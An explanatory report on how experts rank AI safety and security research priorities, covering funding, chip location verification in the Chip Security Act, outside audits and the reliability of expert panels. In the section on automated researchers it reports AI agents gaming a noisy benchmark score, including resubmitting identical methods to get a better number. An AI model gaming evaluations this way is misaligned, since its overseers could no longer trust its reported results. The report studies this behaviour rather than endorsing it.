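Policymakers could be misled if the teams testing models lack computing power. If one team has enough to let a model work on a break-in for an hour and another has enough for a week, only the second may see it succeed. The first team would then overstate the model's safety.

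The questions probably influenced these findings. The Paris Peace Forum's questionnaire, *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026), was meant to "diagnose dysfunctions" in research funding and asked about barriers in almost every part. Respondents who thought the system worked fairly well had few natural places to say so. It also asked which areas need the most urgent research and which risks are most plausible within one to three years, but all the answers were free text, so there were no ratings to average.

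The white paper quotes respondents from several countries without naming them. It reports that participants came from ten countries, but not the number of participants or how many of them mentioned each obstacle. The five obstacles are plausible, and some match problems that Reuel and colleagues had already catalogued, but readers can't tell which obstacle most respondents considered the worst.

The organisers have not yet published a list of research priorities. They plan a "roadmap" that researchers and funders will agree on, and have scheduled the first results for the ninth Paris Peace Forum in November 2026. Involving funders from the start could help, because they can say which projects they cannot support.

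### Who asks, who answers and who pays

| | AI Forge | National Academies | Paris consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asks** | DARPA, NSF and CAISI, within fields the White House chose | NSF | Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA |
| **Who answers** | AI companies and government agencies | Security specialists from universities, companies and government | Researchers and funders in ten countries |
| **Who would pay for the research** | The programme itself | NSF or others, with no grants attached yet | Existing public and private funders |
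| **Result so far** | Two lists of challenges and a closed first call | A meeting, with the paper still to come | A white paper, with the roadmap still to come |

AI Forge went from a workshop to a call for proposals in about seven months, largely because the agencies that wanted the list also control the money. That control also keeps other people's problems off the list. For instance, a hospital worried about AI-enabled attacks was not represented at the January workshop, but could benefit from the Paris roadmap. The Paris organisers consulted a wider range of people, but they have no research fund of their own and must persuade others to pay.

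A private funder can also convene experts itself. For its report *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences worked with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks to bring together researchers from industry and universities. The group distilled existing reports and expert opinion into a set of needs for securing AI agents. A funder that runs such an exercise does not have to wait for an outside panel, but it also decides whom to invite.

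### Where the money already goes

A roadmap competes with funders' existing plans. Until recently, most money for AI safety research came from a few philanthropic organisations, mainly in the United States and Britain. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had made about $330 million in grants by 2023. It expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, enough for 26 AI Forge projects at the first cycle's maximum funding. Through its support, its view of what matters influenced fellowships, university grants and new institutions at once.

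Depending on so few funders is risky. A research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the researchers suddenly lost their support.

Cybersecurity has had a separate set of funders. The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on its Cyber Initiative before ending it in 2023. In July 2026 it announced another $100 million over five years for a programme on emerging technology and security. Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats is one of its core priorities. This is one of the largest commitments to the subject of the Paris consultation, and Hewlett made it before the roadmap existed.

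The white paper estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in advancing AI. Its notes imply a wider gap, since they put investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and philanthropic spending on safety and security research at about $200 million. Even $100 billion of investment would make the ratio 500 to 1.

Public money is growing, but much of it is not available to outside researchers. Japan's AI safety institute evaluates models but does not fund external research, and Germany's planned institute would do the same. Italy has set aside up to €1 billion in venture capital for AI and cybersecurity companies. Canada does fund publishable research, in projects worth several million dollars each. Britain has one of the most developed sets of public grants for AI safety. The largest, the Alignment Project,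 pools money from several sources and was the first international fund of its kind, though its opening round has closed. A priority list is most useful to funders like Canada and Britain, which can give grants to the people who read it.

Even a funding call that closely follows a priority list may change research less than intended. A 2026 study by the Research on Research Institute, cited by the Paris Peace Forum, found that themed calls shift research gradually, and by about as much as unthemed funding does. New money tends to strengthen groups that already work together. Some respondents also said they adapt their projects to funders' priorities rather than to the gaps they consider most important. A funder that receives many proposals on its chosen topic could therefore wrongly conclude that researchers consider that topic the most important.

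Slow funding is another difficulty. An American philanthropy representative told the organisers that it takes about five months, at best, to get from a call for proposals to payment. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, models could handle tasks about twice as long by the time the money arrived, and about 12 times as long by the time a year-long project ended. A test that was hard for models when it was proposed might be easy for them before the team could use it.

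Faster funding decisions would not necessarily be better. The white paper cites a 2018 study of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, in which reviewers who read the same proposal agreed little more than chance would predict. The white paper also describes remedies that funders in other fields have tried. Some reserve money for risky projects, or treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a sign of an original idea. The Volkswagen Foundation has drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality check. A lottery is quick and can't favour well-known applicants, but it can't give preference to projects that address the most urgent problem on a list.

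### Priorities or shared infrastructure

The Paris organisers argue that investment is fragmented partly because nobody has a shared map of what funders support and where the main gaps are, and they intend their roadmap to provide one. But an independent researcher in Switzerland whom they consulted thought the field already broadly knows what to study. "What we lack is the shared, governed substrate", the researcher wrote, meaning common infrastructure that makes studies comparable, repeatable and safe to run on a large scale.

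Much of the evidence supports the researcher. For example, the IAPS survey, the Irregular and RAND workshop and the Singapore Consensus all gave high priority to overseeing AI agents, so another list that did the same would add little. At least three of the five obstacles (testing, access and computing power) would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank priorities. If two teams tested the same model's cyberattack abilities with different tasks and budgets and reached opposite conclusions, ranking such tests first would not show which team was right, but giving both teams the same tasks, model access and computing power might.

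However, infrastructure projects also compete for money. A funder might have to choose between a secure environment for testing cyberattacks, a database of incidents and a pool of computing power, and expert panels could rank these as they rank research topics. Reuel and colleagues' catalogue already includes computing power for researchers outside industry, and the Irregular and RAND panel scored a hub for shared security resources. The organisers also don't report how many respondents shared the Swiss researcher's view.

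AI Forge offers a little of both, since its teams receive access to models and computing power along with a challenge to work on. But a project lasts only a year, while a shared testing platform needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Researchers at foreign universities also can't lead projects. In July 2026, the European Commission announced a secure testing platform for cybersecurity and plans for structured access to advanced models. When the white paper came out that month, the Commission had not decided whether the measures would support independent researchers or mainly regulators and companies.

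## How technical priorities reach standards and legislation

A law can resemble an expert recommendation without owing anything to it, because lawmakers may have taken the same idea from a company, a newspaper or another country. Four questions help to establish whether a panel had any influence:

1. Did the experts publish before lawmakers drafted the measure?
2. Does the measure, or an official account of it, cite them?
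3. Did any of them help to draft it?
4. Would the measure probably have come anyway?

Publishing a priority before it appears in a standard or law shows only that a panel could have influenced the text. A citation is better evidence, although officials sometimes add one to support a decision they have already made. The best evidence that a panel affected the wording is that it helped with the drafting. Whether the outcome would have been the same without the panel is the hardest question, because nobody can observe that case, but a scandal just before a vote is a good reason to doubt that experts were decisive.

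Experts can influence some parts of a measure but not others. In AI Forge, for example, the White House chose the three fields before the experts met, so the experts could have influenced only the challenges within those fields.

### How a chip can show where it is

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, warns that such totals are very uncertain because researchers can only work from detected smuggling. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

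Location verification is meant to help officials notice this. In the "ping-based" version, which Reuel and colleagues had listed as an idea, a trusted server times the chip's reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which shows which chip is answering. Because the signal cannot outrun light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

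A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in fibre-optic cables travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely in a straight line, so the chip is usually much closer than that 1,500 km limit. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

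An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. The method can confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but it can't prove that one has been smuggled. A reply could be late or missing because the chip is in China, the network is congested or somebody switched off the server, so officials would still need to investigate.

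Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to check for diverted chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS and ping-based methods. They required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. In the more than 10 million scenarios they then simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. Feldgoise still told Tavenner that ping-based verification has serious limitations, and recommends inspections as a supplement.

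Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's replies to the check would be the same in both cases.

### What the bills require

According to Mulligan's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and four House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later. The location verification requirement has since become looser.

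| | Original bill (May 2025) | Committee version (March 2026) | Amendment to the defence bill (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline after enactment** | 180 days | One year | One year |
| **What exported chips need** | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that can show whether a chip was diverted | The same |
| **How strict the duty is** | Feasible and appropriate techniques | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as the Commerce Department's own recommendations support it |

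The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), accepts ping-based checks and on-site audits. A company based in the United States could instead attest that all its chips are accounted for, if it certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. The Commerce Department could also approve other mechanisms.

The amendment does not direct the department to require a "kill switch" that disables a chip, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It exempts chips inside the United States. The department could also waive the rules if, among other conditions, it finds that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

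The department would have to consult specialists from industry, universities and research organisations, then tell Congress within 210 days which mechanisms it plans to propose and what research would make them more robust. The department, which also has to enforce the rule, would therefore be giving Congress a short list of research priorities.

By 9 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The final wording may differ from the June text.

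### Did experts put location checks in the bill?

The experts' work came before the bill. The IAPS paper was online by May 2024, a year earlier, and found that software-only checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. Reuel and colleagues included chip location in their catalogue that year, and the hardware workshop that O'Gara and colleagues describe took place that August. A separate, undated brief, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors but warns readers not to treat it as a statement of their views.

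Other expert work came too late to have inspired the bill. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held working-group discussions on enforcing chip controls, which Tang and Tran (2026) reported on in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* nine months after Cotton introduced the bill. The CSET interview appeared in October 2026. The report and the interview could still affect how officials carry out the law.

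The June amendment cites no panel or paper. It refers to a "trusted landmark server", a term researchers use when locating computers on the internet, so somebody with technical knowledge probably advised the drafters. But the term is too common to identify that person.

It is also unclear who outside Congress helped with the wording. The best-documented technical discussions were with Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the House bill, worked through technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives were experts but not an expert panel, and Nvidia favours looser export controls.

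Congress would probably have acted on smuggling anyway. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment had given the effort new urgency. In December, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about smuggling, and according to The Business Times, the resulting criticism won support for the package. Advocates had also been pressing for the bill, including the Center for AI Safety, which argued partly that the White House had already told officials in its AI plan to explore location verification.

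These events explain why lawmakers wanted to act, but not why they chose this technique. Most likely, specialists had already made a workable method available when smuggling became a political problem. Rankings are much less likely to have influenced the choice. The closest area in the IAPS survey, monitoring built into chips, ranked in the lower half for importance, and none of the 20 published projects from the Irregular and RAND workshop was about locating chips.

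### Audits by outsiders

Independent evaluation is a more common request. The Irregular and RAND panel scored audit protocols highly, and the mixed group at Fathom's meeting also wanted independent verification. By December 2026, the United States had four measures or proposals resembling these requests.

The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

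*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| | Status | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | Voluntary | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
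| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposal | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for some harm to third parties; most measures start after 18 months |

Gekker and colleagues published their workshop's results two months before the accord, but the timing and the shared topic are not enough to show that the workshop influenced it. Governments had the idea of outside auditors much earlier. AI companies made voluntary commitments on testing at the Bletchley summit in 2023, before any of the recent rankings existed. Outside audit is also familiar from finance, and an official who wanted to check on AI companies would hardly need an AI panel to suggest it.

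The workshop's participants rated the writing of protocols for what auditors should examine and how, but the accord's first deadline is for hiring the auditors. The minimum standards for internal controls follow a month later, so an auditor who starts work on 1 January could spend the first month without an agreed minimum to check those controls against.

The measures also differ in who the evaluator works for. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, who may fear losing a client. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would place evaluators inside a company, and they would not depend on that company for their fees. An expert who asks for "independent" evaluation might accept one arrangement and reject the other.

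### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, between 684 federal AI documents and the judgements of the 272 experts in the MIT Delphi study. The documents come from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. They date from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 and include proposals as well as enacted laws.

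The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored how thoroughly each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention, and 3 a clear description of governance measures, typically several sentences or a paragraph. The Delphi experts had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on the risk that also mentioned the sector:

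gap = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − share of documents

For example, only 20% of the documents on fraud and scams mention finance. If the experts' average rating for finance were a full 5, the gap would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The team combined each sector's 24 gaps into one score that gives extra weight to large gaps, then calculated a second score that also reflects how detailed the coverage is.

Finance and health care had the largest gaps on the second score. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mention the sector and 36 cover it in detail. Public administration appears in 392 documents, 269 of which cover it in detail, although experts considered it less vulnerable to most risks.

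Coverage of individual risks is just as uneven. Security weaknesses in AI systems appear in 332 documents. Risks from interactions between AI agents appear in nine, and only one of those covers them in detail, even though the subject ranked high in the IAPS survey. Concentration of power, which the Delphi panel put among its five most severe risks, appears in 21 documents, and only one covers it in detail.

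Finance and health care already have many laws that apply to AI without being about it, and AGORA generally leaves such laws out, so these gaps do not show that banks and hospitals lack rules. The formula also produces a gap for almost every sector, because a document on military AI counts toward the gap for hospitals even though hospitals are outside its scope. A short proposal is given the same weight as a major executive order. The Chip Security Act is itself in AGORA, and its entry, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), lists it as not enacted.

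The coding also warrants some caution, because the MIT project chose Claude after comparing several language models with expert reviewers on only six documents. The appendix also swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. This may be only a printing error, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the figure for fraud in finance describes a different risk.

The documents end in January 2026 and the Delphi panel's results came out in June, so neither the gaps between them nor a close match could show whether lawmakers listened to the panel.

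### When the law needs a method that does not exist yet

If a law requires a method that researchers have not yet developed, someone still has to decide what counts as compliance. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, developers have to justify the tests they use until official standards are published.

Hung and colleagues describe a similar problem in American documents. Some direct agencies to draw up a roadmap for dealing with security weaknesses but give no criteria for assessing the result. The people responsible may then struggle to work out what compliance means, or pass the responsibility to one another.

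The June amendment on chips requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. This avoids imposing a duty that companies can't meet, but it may also let them choose the weakest option the department accepts. A company's own attestation is cheaper than an inspection but much less useful if that company is smuggling chips.

One answer is to legislate now and improve the method later, which the amendment allows. If it became law in December 2026, the department would have until December 2027 to issue the final rule and until December 2028 to complete its first review of possible improvements. The department could then take up to two more years to require stronger mechanisms. Waiting for better science would delay all these dates, and legislation is slow anyway. One enacted measure that Hung and colleagues examined took 664 days from proposal to enactment.

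Waiting for a method to be declared ready can also give opponents of the law too much power. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm it, so the evidence is one supporter's recollection. If Foster is right, lawmakers could have waited a long time for the industry to declare the method ready.

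The case for waiting is that a poor method can itself do harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location function could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips run. A flaw in a widely used mechanism could affect many chips at once.

A rule can also entrench a weak practice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, objects that the bill accepts "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date could bring smuggled chips back for the day or, more easily, hide the evidence. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long given how quickly AI may advance, so caution about the method does not have to mean delay.

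Legislating now seems the better choice for chip location. A basic method exists, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published by IAPS, describes a range of export checks that could be in place in about a year. Engineers can update software after they find a flaw, and a chip that stops replying at least fails visibly. If the checks miss some smugglers, officials can still use the tips and intelligence they rely on today. The security risk is a reason to test the software carefully before the final rule, and the one-year deadline leaves some time for that.

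It is hard to tell when a safety test for an AI model has failed, because a clean result may only mean that the test missed something. The MONITOR Act would depend heavily on such results, since officials would have to decide before release whether to approve a model. Suppose they required an AI agent to be 85% accurate. With a test as imprecise as the one in Anka Reuel's example, an agent that scored 90% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 100%, so officials could not tell whether it met the requirement.

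That is a good argument against writing precise pass marks into law now, but not against all legislation. Lawmakers could already require companies to give evaluators access, keep records and report serious incidents, since none of these needs a perfect test. They could leave the pass marks to a regulator who can revise them as the tests improve. Those who prefer to wait should specify what they are waiting for, such as a test that can narrow Reuel's range from 28 percentage points to five, because otherwise they could keep waiting for a better test indefinitely.

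## How reliable expert priorities are

An expert who ranks one research area above another is predicting that the same effort will do more good in the higher-ranked area. The ranking is right if moving money from the lower area to the higher one reduces harm. Nobody can observe this directly, because a funder who pays for tests of cyberattack abilities never sees what the same money would have done for confidential computing.

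Some parts of the prediction are easier to check than others. The tractability ratings in the IAPS survey, for example, covered two years, after which it is possible to check whether the expected advances happened. It is much harder to find out whether those advances prevented any disasters. A list can also be wrong because it omits something, as the 2024 hardware workshop's questions omitted rounding errors.

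Without such checks, organisers mostly report how far their experts agreed, which doesn't by itself show how often the experts were right. Suppose two judges compare pairs of projects, and each picks the better project 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Under the same assumption, two judges who are each right only 10% of the time also agree on 82%.

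### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on proposals for AI safety research. The researchers wanted to know whether AI models can judge such proposals, so they needed human judgements to compare the models with.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

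| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Only those made with "strong" confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, which also had scores at least two points apart | 77% (estimated from 85 pairs) |
| The final pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% (50 pairs) |

The researchers' first impressions agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion raised agreement only among those who felt strongly confident afterwards, so the 77% figure describes the clearest cases. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but a funder's hard decisions are mostly between projects that look about equally good, where agreement may be much closer to 53%.

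More time might have helped. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Effort raters in the Irregular and RAND study had even less time, under a minute per project if they rated them all.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which may not be a mistake. The promise score applies one weighting of importance and tractability to everyone.

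The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model clearly beat chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers, because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

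The comparison is a little unfair because the models had no discussion partner. One of the creators conceded in the comments that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Even so, funders don't yet have a good reason to replace a panel with a model.

People and models are both scored against labels that record which proposal a researcher preferred. The benchmark does not test what either project would have achieved, so a 77% match does not show how often researchers pick the more useful project.

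### Why three experts may not be much better than one

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Treat the 77% for a moment as the chance that one expert picks the better of two projects. If three such experts vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

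With *p* = 0.77, this is 0.457 + 0.409, or about 87%. Five experts would reach about 92%. But the gain depends heavily on how often each expert is right. If each is right 53% of the time, three experts reach only about 54%, and if each is right less than half the time, a larger panel does worse than a smaller one.

The bigger problem is the assumption that experts err independently. Suppose they all learned the same mistaken idea, which leads every one of them to the wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs. Each can still be right 77% of the time overall by being right on about 96% of the other pairs. The majority of three is then right about 80% of the time, rather than the 87% expected if their errors were independent, and a panel of a thousand couldn't do better than 80%.

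AI safety is a small field, so its experts may well share the same mistakes. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten raters through two organisations, and the IAPS survey and the first Singapore list shared some of their sources. Colleagues read the same papers and hear the same arguments, and people who work for similar companies may have similar reasons to favour a topic, such as the commercial interests disclosed in the Irregular and RAND study. When the survey, the workshop and the Singapore contributors all favour overseeing AI agents, their agreement is stronger evidence than one panel's opinion but weaker than agreement among three independent panels.

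Discussion and Delphi rounds correct misreadings, but they can also spread a persuasive person's error through the group. It therefore matters that Baig and colleagues checked each label against researchers from a different discussion. If they had compared the two people who had just talked to each other, higher agreement might have meant only that one had persuaded the other.

### When AI agents beat researchers' ideas

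If experts' judgement is this uncertain, it may be better to try many ideas and see which work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this approach on ten kinds of AI misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever users believe.

For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, looked at the score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method closed. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for agreeing with users) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task). They also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

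For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

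The contest was unequal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, the highest is probably partly luck. Some of the agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between people and machines.

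In 30 further runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. So when a benchmark already measures a failure, asking experts to rank possible methods may add little, since agents can try the methods. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4 in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher's. At those rates, $10 million buys about 67,000 hours of human work or 2.5 million hours of agent work, excluding the cost of chips for experiments. Experts who rated tractability in early 2025 could not have taken this into account.

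But people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and a panel that sets priorities makes the same kind of choice. The blogger frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws a similar distinction: agents can take over work that involves improving an easily checked number, but researchers still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. Other fields provide some evidence for this. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Similarly, in *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments for a problem that somebody else had set.

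Many governance tools also lack a benchmark that an AI agent could work on. A method for detecting hidden training has to work against a government that is trying to hide it, and no public test reproduces that. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing such hard-to-check research to AI could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. Expert judgement is therefore hardest to replace in these areas, and also hardest to check.

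### What grant reviewers' record shows

Medical research has a longer record, because its funders keep reviewers' scores and other researchers can track how the projects turned out. Grant reviewers judge individual proposals rather than whole research areas, so the comparison is indirect.

The 2018 study of applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found agreement close to chance, much as *TASTE* did before the discussions.

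Reviewers' record on accuracy is better, up to a point. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents, and a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations. A year later, Ferric Fang and two colleagues reanalysed the grants that had scored in the top fifth and found that scores within this group predicted productivity poorly. Reviewers may be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones but not rank the strong ones. If the same holds for research areas, a funder can reasonably take the top 15 of the IAPS survey more seriously than the bottom 15, but shouldn't care much whether an area came third or ninth, especially since so few people rated each one.

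The evidence on whether experts favour their own fields is mixed. In another study of the NIH, Li found that reviewers were biased towards work related to their own but also better at judging its quality, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the bias. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite bias in an experiment at an American medical school, where 142 researchers each scored the same 15 proposals. The researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists see more of the flaws. They also gave lower scores to very novel proposals.

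Respondents to the IAPS survey chose which categories they rated. If specialists are harsher on the areas they know best, their low score for the study of training algorithms is less convincing than it seemed. Asking some outsiders to rate the same areas could have provided a check.

### How fast a list ages

A judgement that was right when experts made it can become wrong within a year or two. Judgements of tractability probably go out of date faster than judgements of importance. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is about as important this year as last, but how difficult it is can change as soon as somebody publishes a new technique.

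Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified, is a good example. In the winter of 2024–25, the IAPS respondents disagreed more about building AI systems that people can verify in this way than about any other area. By November 2026, Hall and Myers were describing AI as solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip". If AI can write long proofs cheaply, one obstacle to formal verification has become much smaller, though others remain, such as stating mathematically what "safe" means. The respondents who doubted that $10 million would achieve much may have been right at the time, but their judgement may now be out of date.

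The survey's two-year period ends between December 2026 and March 2027, so a funder who still uses its tractability scores is relying on forecasts for a period that is almost over. AI Forge avoids this problem by updating its priorities every six months, but they can change before its year-long projects finish. A compromise that takes less work would be to ask experts about tractability every year and about importance less often, with an extra round when a major result appears.

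Each new round should keep some of the same experts and the same wording. Otherwise nobody can tell whether opinions changed or only the membership, which makes the two Singapore editions hard to compare.

### Disagreement and wider recruitment

Organisers could publish how many people gave each score and why some disagreed. The Singapore list leaves out dissent, which is useful because some of it can be tested. If two experts disagree about an area because one expects a safety filter to fail on larger models, a small experiment could settle the matter before a funder commits $10 million.

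Recruiting from more places makes shared mistakes less likely, although the newcomers may know less about the subject. The panel can still become more accurate. Three experts who always think alike and are right 77% of the time are also right 77% of the time as a panel, while three people who are each right only 70% of the time but make unrelated mistakes are right about 78% of the time by majority vote.

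Recruiting more widely can also change which questions a panel prioritizes. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared registered trials with the research priorities that British patients and clinicians had set jointly. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, but 37% of those in trials without commercial funding and 86% of those in commercial trials. A panel of people who run drug trials could have agreed perfectly and still missed much of what patients wanted to know. AI governance panels might find a similar mismatch if they recruited people who have to use governance tools, such as inspectors, or people who live with the decisions of AI systems.

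### How to score the 2025 survey

None of these remedies shows whether a list was any good, which somebody can only learn by scoring it in hindsight. The IAPS survey is the best candidate for this because O'Brien and colleagues published a score for each of 76 areas and asked about a fixed period.

The main difficulty is choosing a measure of success. *TastyBench*, which tests AI models' research judgement, uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations. This is easy to measure and needs no experts, but a tool that every inspector uses might have few citations, while a popular method used only in laboratories might have thousands. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gives AI models only the literature up to 2025 and compares the research they propose with what scientists published in 2026. Restricting the evidence to a cutoff date is worth copying because it prevents hindsight from influencing the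 proposals. But the comparison rewards guessing what researchers will do next, and they may all be working on the wrong problems. A widely read priority list could also look accurate because it steered people towards its top areas.

A better test would ask what each area produced. It could run as follows in the spring of 2027:

1. Pair the areas so that each pair is far apart in the ranking: 1st with 39th, 2nd with 40th, and so on down to 38th with 76th.
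2. For each area, write a short file on what changed after March 2025: results that others reproduced, tools that developers or regulators now use, and roughly how much money went in.
3. Give each pair of files to two judges who took no part in the survey and have not seen its scores. Ask them, separately, which area made more progress for the money.
4. Count how often the area with the higher score for tractability won, and do the same for the promise score.
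5. Compare the results with a simple rule, such as always choosing the area with more papers in 2024.

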